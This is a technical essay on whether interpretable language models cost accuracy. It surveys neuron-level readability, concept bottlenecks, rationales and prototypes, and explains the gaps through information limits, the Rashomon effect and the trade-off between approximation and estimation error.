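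Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, perplexity would rise by about 6%.

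Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given these descriptions, was 95% accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a given neuron. For a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

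*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers a reason why neurons may seem to mix unrelated concepts more than they do. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", which is correct for John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

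The Goodfire result looks weaker on other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss increase within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

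Reading an ordinary model neuron by neuron does not reduce its accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. But an explanation that covers only the strongest activations describes a slightly worse model than the one people use, and for a large model it can still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons per token. Being able to read the neurons would not make the connections between them readable. In the study by Turner and colleagues, the tokens "IN" and "utions" are easy to read, but the large weight between them is misleading.

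## When the accuracy loss appears and when it vanishes

In the experiments on language backbones, accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 16 percentage points to a loss of 29. The table compares the main cases. Tan and colleagues built the four-concept bottleneck, De Santis and colleagues the one with yes-or-no concepts, and Sun and colleagues the one with machine-written concepts. Dai and Goebel built the 10% rationale model.

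| Case | Backbone | What people can read | Side path | Matched with baseline? | Accuracy gap (points) | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-concept bottleneck, CEBaB | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | Weighted sum of concepts | No | Extra concept labels | −2.65 to −0.38 | Human labelling |
| Four-concept bottleneck, CEBaB | LSTM | Weighted sum of concepts | No | Extra labels, weak baseline | +15.90 | Human labelling |
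| Yes-or-no concepts | Mixtral 8x7B, frozen | Weighted sum of concepts | No | Same frozen backbone | −29.06 and −17.37 | Results vary widely between runs |
| CLMN, final output | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LSTM | Concepts beside the prediction | Yes | Extra concept labels | −0.35 to +0.35 | Rules may explain a different rating |
| CLMN, rules | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LSTM | Fuzzy rules | Partly, since a network writes the rules | Extra concept labels | −9.46 to −0.67 | Rules can misuse concept names |
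| Machine-written concepts | RoBERTa, GPT-2, Gemma 2 | 208 to 476 concepts | No, but concepts encode the class | Mostly | −1.85 to +2.32 | Long explanations |
| FRESH | BERT | 10% to 30% of the words | No | Best of four variants | −9 to −1 (macro F1) | A second classifier |
| 10% rationale | BERT Base | About 10% of the tokens | No, but the selection can encode the answer | Nearly | −0.2 | Two copies of BERT |
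| Fact lists | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Lists of simple facts | No | Nearly | −13.9 to −1.9 | A larger model to extract the facts |
| B-cos | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa | Contribution of each word | No, but an unreadable network sets the weights | Mostly | −4.83 to −0.05 | More bias |
| ProSeNet, Yelp | LSTM | Similar training examples | No | Yes | −0.2 and −0.1 | Tested on short reviews only |
| PRISM | GPT-style, up to 1.6B | Prototypes | Yes | Mostly | −2.35 to +0.06 | Perplexity 5% to 16% higher |
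| Steerling's concept layer | Small language models | 33,732 named concepts | Yes | Nearly | Not published | A loss offset of unpublished size |
| Concepts-only language model | Small GPT-2-style | 623 concepts | No | Mostly | Not measured | Over 10 times the perplexity |
| SoLU | Transformers up to 50B | Some of the neurons | An extra LayerNorm acts like one | Yes | Not measured, equal loss | Hidden features |
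| Sparse weights | Small GPT-2-style | Small circuits | No | Larger model than the baseline | Not measured, equal loss | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

The table's rows differ in task, backbone and readable part all at once, so the table alone cannot show why some accuracy gaps are small and others large. Learning theory suggests several causes, and some of the experiments can test them.

### Information the readable part leaves out

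A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when two texts that deserve different answers have the same concepts. This loss has an exact lower limit. Let *X* be the text, *C* the concepts computed from it and *Y* the right answer. The log loss of a model is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the right answer. No predictor that reads the text can have a lower log loss than *H*(*Y*|*X*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. For a predictor that sees only the concepts, the limit is *H*(*Y*|*C*), so

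least extra log loss = *H*(*Y*|*C*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

The difference is never negative, and it is zero only if the text says nothing more about the answer once the concepts are known.

In an invented example, 100 reviews all praise the food and service and mention neither ambiance nor noise. They share all four aspect labels, but half have five stars and half have four. A model given only the labels can do no better than assign each rating a probability of 50%. Its log loss is 1 bit, and it is right half the time.

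The wording of the reviews predicts their ratings better than the labels do. Suppose 50 of the reviews are enthusiastic ("I would drive two hours for this") and 90% of those have five stars, while only 10% of the 50 lukewarm ones do. A model that reads the text can reach a log loss of 0.47 bits and an accuracy of 90%. On this group, a model that sees only the labels has a log loss 0.53 bits higher and an accuracy 40 points lower, and more training cannot close either gap. If such reviews make up a twentieth of the dataset and using only the labels loses no accuracy elsewhere, the overall accuracy gap is −2 points.

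Losing information does not always lower accuracy. In another group of reviews with identical labels, 80% have three stars and 20% have two. Given the text, the chance of three stars is 95% for half of the reviews and 65% for the rest. Using only the labels loses 0.11 bits of information per review, but three stars is the best guess for every review with or without the text, so accuracy stays at 80%.

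The formula depends on the information the concept layer passes on, regardless of the concepts' names, so leakage reduces the accuracy loss. A side path around the concept layer can remove the loss.

Even when the concepts contain enough information to determine the answer, a readable predictor may be unable to compute it. For example, Barbiero points out that a weighted sum cannot compute an answer that depends on the square of a concept. In De Santis and colleagues' experiments on CEBaB, replacing the linear predictor recovered between half and two thirds of the accuracy loss.

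Some of the accuracy losses in the table must come from the form of the model or from its training, rather than from missing information. B-cos classifiers take the whole text as input, and PRISM's residual restores whatever its prototypes leave out, yet both usually did worse than their baselines.

### Many equally accurate models

Restricting the choice of models doesn't reduce accuracy if one of the allowed models is as accurate as the best excluded one. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

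Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this observation into an argument that accurate simple models are likely to exist. Their Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose training error *L*(*f*) is close to the lowest possible:

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best model) + θ

If the best model gets 10% of the examples wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set.

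Suppose the simple models were a random sample of *k* models from a much larger collection of complex models with a Rashomon ratio of *r*. The chance that none of them is in the Rashomon set would be about (1 − *r*)^*k*. If 1% of the complex models are in the set, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is too. If only 0.1% are in the set, about 4,600 simple models are needed for the same chance.

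The paper acknowledges that real simple models are not a random sample, so it also considers the case where every complex model has a simple one close to it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) illustrates this with polynomials. If all functions within a large enough distance of a complicated polynomial are accurate, they will include a polynomial of lower degree.

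Noisy tasks favour this argument. A task is noisy if the input does not settle the answer, as when a court tries to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise leads to simpler models:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss. If a model is wrong on 10% of examples and someone flips a fifth of the labels at random, its error rises to 26% and the variance of its loss from 0.09 to 0.19.
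2. Models chosen for their fit to the training data then do worse on new data.
3. The analyst notices this during validation and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

They observed the last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. Noise also shrinks the differences between models. In the same example, the error of a model that is wrong on 15% of clean labels would rise to 29%, and its disadvantage would fall from five points to three. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data requires simpler models even if a complex process generated the data, because a complex model would also fit the noise.

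This evidence comes from tabular data. Rudin thinks language tasks mostly have little noise, just as an image of a chair always contains a chair. She writes that complex neural networks dominate on such tasks and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker. Star ratings are noisier, since two diners can write much the same review and choose different ratings. But the results in the table don't suggest that noise reduces the loss. The four-concept bottleneck lost up to 2.65 points on star ratings, while models with machine-written concepts lost nothing on DBpedia, where the text nearly always determines the class. This is a weak test, because the two methods also differ in many other ways.

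*Interpretable Machine Learning* relays a practical rule that similar scores from several very different algorithms indicate a large Rashomon set. On CEBaB, the scores of the ordinary backbones in Tan and colleagues' experiments differed by up to 31 points, which suggests a small set. On positive and negative Yelp reviews, the scores of an LSTM and RoBERTa differed by only two points, though on different selections of reviews. Readable models lost little accuracy there, as the rule would predict.

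Even a large Rashomon set may not contain a model with a particular architecture. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. The set might contain an accurate bottleneck with 12 concepts but none with the four concepts that the researchers chose. Semenova and colleagues concede that nobody can check their main assumption, because it concerns errors on all possible data.

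Their guarantee is loose as well. Suppose a simple model exists whose true error is within γ of the best complex model's. With 95% probability, the lowest training error among the simple models is then at most

γ + √( ln 20 / (2*n*) )

above the best complex model's true error, where *n* is the number of training examples. For the 1,755 training reviews in CEBaB, the square root is 2.9 percentage points, more than any pretrained backbone lost with the four-concept bottleneck.

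Researchers must also find the accurate readable model. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin objects that he was grading the trees that his own algorithm, CART, could find. Better trees of the same size may have existed, and newer algorithms can search for them in seconds or minutes.

### When a restriction raises accuracy

A readable model can be more accurate than an unrestricted one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a rule that allows only some of the available models, and divide a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error, the error of the best allowed model, rises or stays the same when the rule excludes models. Estimation error, the extra error from choosing a model on limited data, can fall because a smaller set of models offers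 fewer ways to overfit.

The standard upper bound on estimation error is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the class's capacity to the number of training examples. With 100 times as much data, the bound is a tenth as large. The table illustrates this with invented errors, in percent.

| Training examples | Model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
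| 1,000 | Unrestricted | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 1,000 | Readable | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 100,000 | Unrestricted | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 100,000 | Readable | 12 | 0.4 | 12.4 |

The same restriction raises accuracy by 3 points on the small dataset and lowers it by 1.5 points on the large one, so studies that report a trade-off and studies that report none can both be right.

Restricting a model prevents less overfitting when the unrestricted model can get almost everything right. The unrestricted model's estimation error may then shrink in proportion to capacity divided by the number of examples, rather than the square root of that ratio. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, the error would be 1% instead of 10%, ignoring constants, so there is little overfitting to prevent.

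Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate, readable model can exist but be impractical to find. Their example is a rule with three alternatives, such as "good food and good service, or low prices and no queue, or live music". No fast algorithm can always learn such a rule in this form, unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are equal. A fast algorithm can learn an equivalent rule written as a list of conditions that must all hold. But with only ten yes-or-no features, it has to check 8,000 possible conditions, and the resulting list may be too long to read.

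This account assumes two-class tasks, a learner that finds the lowest training error, and a definition of "readable" fixed before anyone sees the training data. Its general bound is uninformative for fine-tuned BERT, whose capacity far exceeds the number of reviews. The cases do not clearly confirm its prediction about small datasets. Proto-lm gained most on a small dataset, but its builders had tuned it more carefully than its baselines. On IMDB, the pretrained bottlenecks did worse against their baselines with 100 training reviews than with over a thousand, the opposite of what the theory suggests. However, the smaller experiment is unreliable because its test set had only 50 reviews.

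### How strong the evidence is for each condition

The table ranks six conditions by how well the experiments support them.

| Rank | Condition | Best evidence | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side path | Controlled comparisons on text by several groups | Removes most of the loss |
| 2 | More concepts or prototypes | Controlled for prototypes on text and concepts on images | Reduces the loss |
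| 3 | More training compute | Controlled, but mostly single runs | Closes the gap with a fixed baseline |
| 4 | Extra labels | Controlled on images and for rationales | Usually raises accuracy |
| 5 | Stronger backbone | One controlled comparison, contradicted elsewhere | Unclear |
| 6 | Task near its ceiling | Pattern across papers | Unclear |

**Side paths.** Madsen and colleagues, Barbiero, and De Santis and colleagues all compared models with and without a side path, a route that bypasses the named concepts, and the models with one performed much better. But a side path makes a model less interpretable. Debot and Marra call a model functionally interpretable if people can follow the formula that produces its answer, and representation interpretable if they can understand everything that enters the formula. A weighted sum of concepts and unnamed side-path values is functionally interpretable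 but not representation interpretable.

**Number of concepts or prototypes.** Without its residual, PRISM predicted much better when it could use more prototypes. For concept bottlenecks on text, the only evidence is a pattern across papers that also differed in task and amount of data. Barbiero examined how Steerling-8B's internal state depends on its named concepts, leaving out the unnamed ones. About 500 of the 33,732 named concepts accounted for nearly all of this dependence. Keeping only the 16 most active made the dependence far easier to inspect but worsened the model's predictions.

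**Training compute.** PRISM overtook its baseline after more training, and extra pretraining recovered almost half of the accuracy B-cos BERT had lost on film reviews. The baseline did not get the same extra training in either experiment, though it would probably have improved too. The results therefore show how much compute it takes to catch up with a fixed score, but not that the gap disappears at equal compute. More compute also does not improve every aspect of readability equally. In the small models that Madsen and colleagues trained, concept recognition improved mainly with model size, while the match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours improved mainly with the amount of training text.

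**Extra labels.** Koh and colleagues isolated the effect of concept labels on images. On text, human-marked evidence raised the scores of rationale models on some tasks but not all. The closest test of concept labels on text is Yang's experiment with the training weights, where training on the labels raised the final accuracy of CLMN's BERT version by 0.9 points without the rule loss and 1.8 points with it. If the labels helped plain BERT as much, the four-concept bottleneck's true accuracy loss with BERT would be 2.4 to 3.2 points instead of 1.5. This estimate is rough because it relies on single runs and a different version of the data.

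The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger backbone reduces the accuracy loss. In Dai and Goebel's controlled comparison, larger versions of BERT lost less accuracy, but in the B-cos results on film reviews, RoBERTa had the most accurate baseline and lost the most. PRISM's losses showed no steady trend with model size.

Accuracy losses are sometimes, but not always, small when the baseline is near its ceiling. With machine-written concepts, RoBERTa and GPT-2 stayed within 0.4 points of their baselines on Yelp and DBpedia, where the baselines exceeded 97%. But B-cos models lost 3 to 5 points on film reviews from baselines of 94% or more. Even a one-point loss can be significant near the ceiling, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors. Ming and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of the ceiling's effect by using the same ProSeNet design for two tasks on short Yelp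 reviews. ProSeNet lost almost nothing on either task, although the baseline was close to its ceiling on only one of them.
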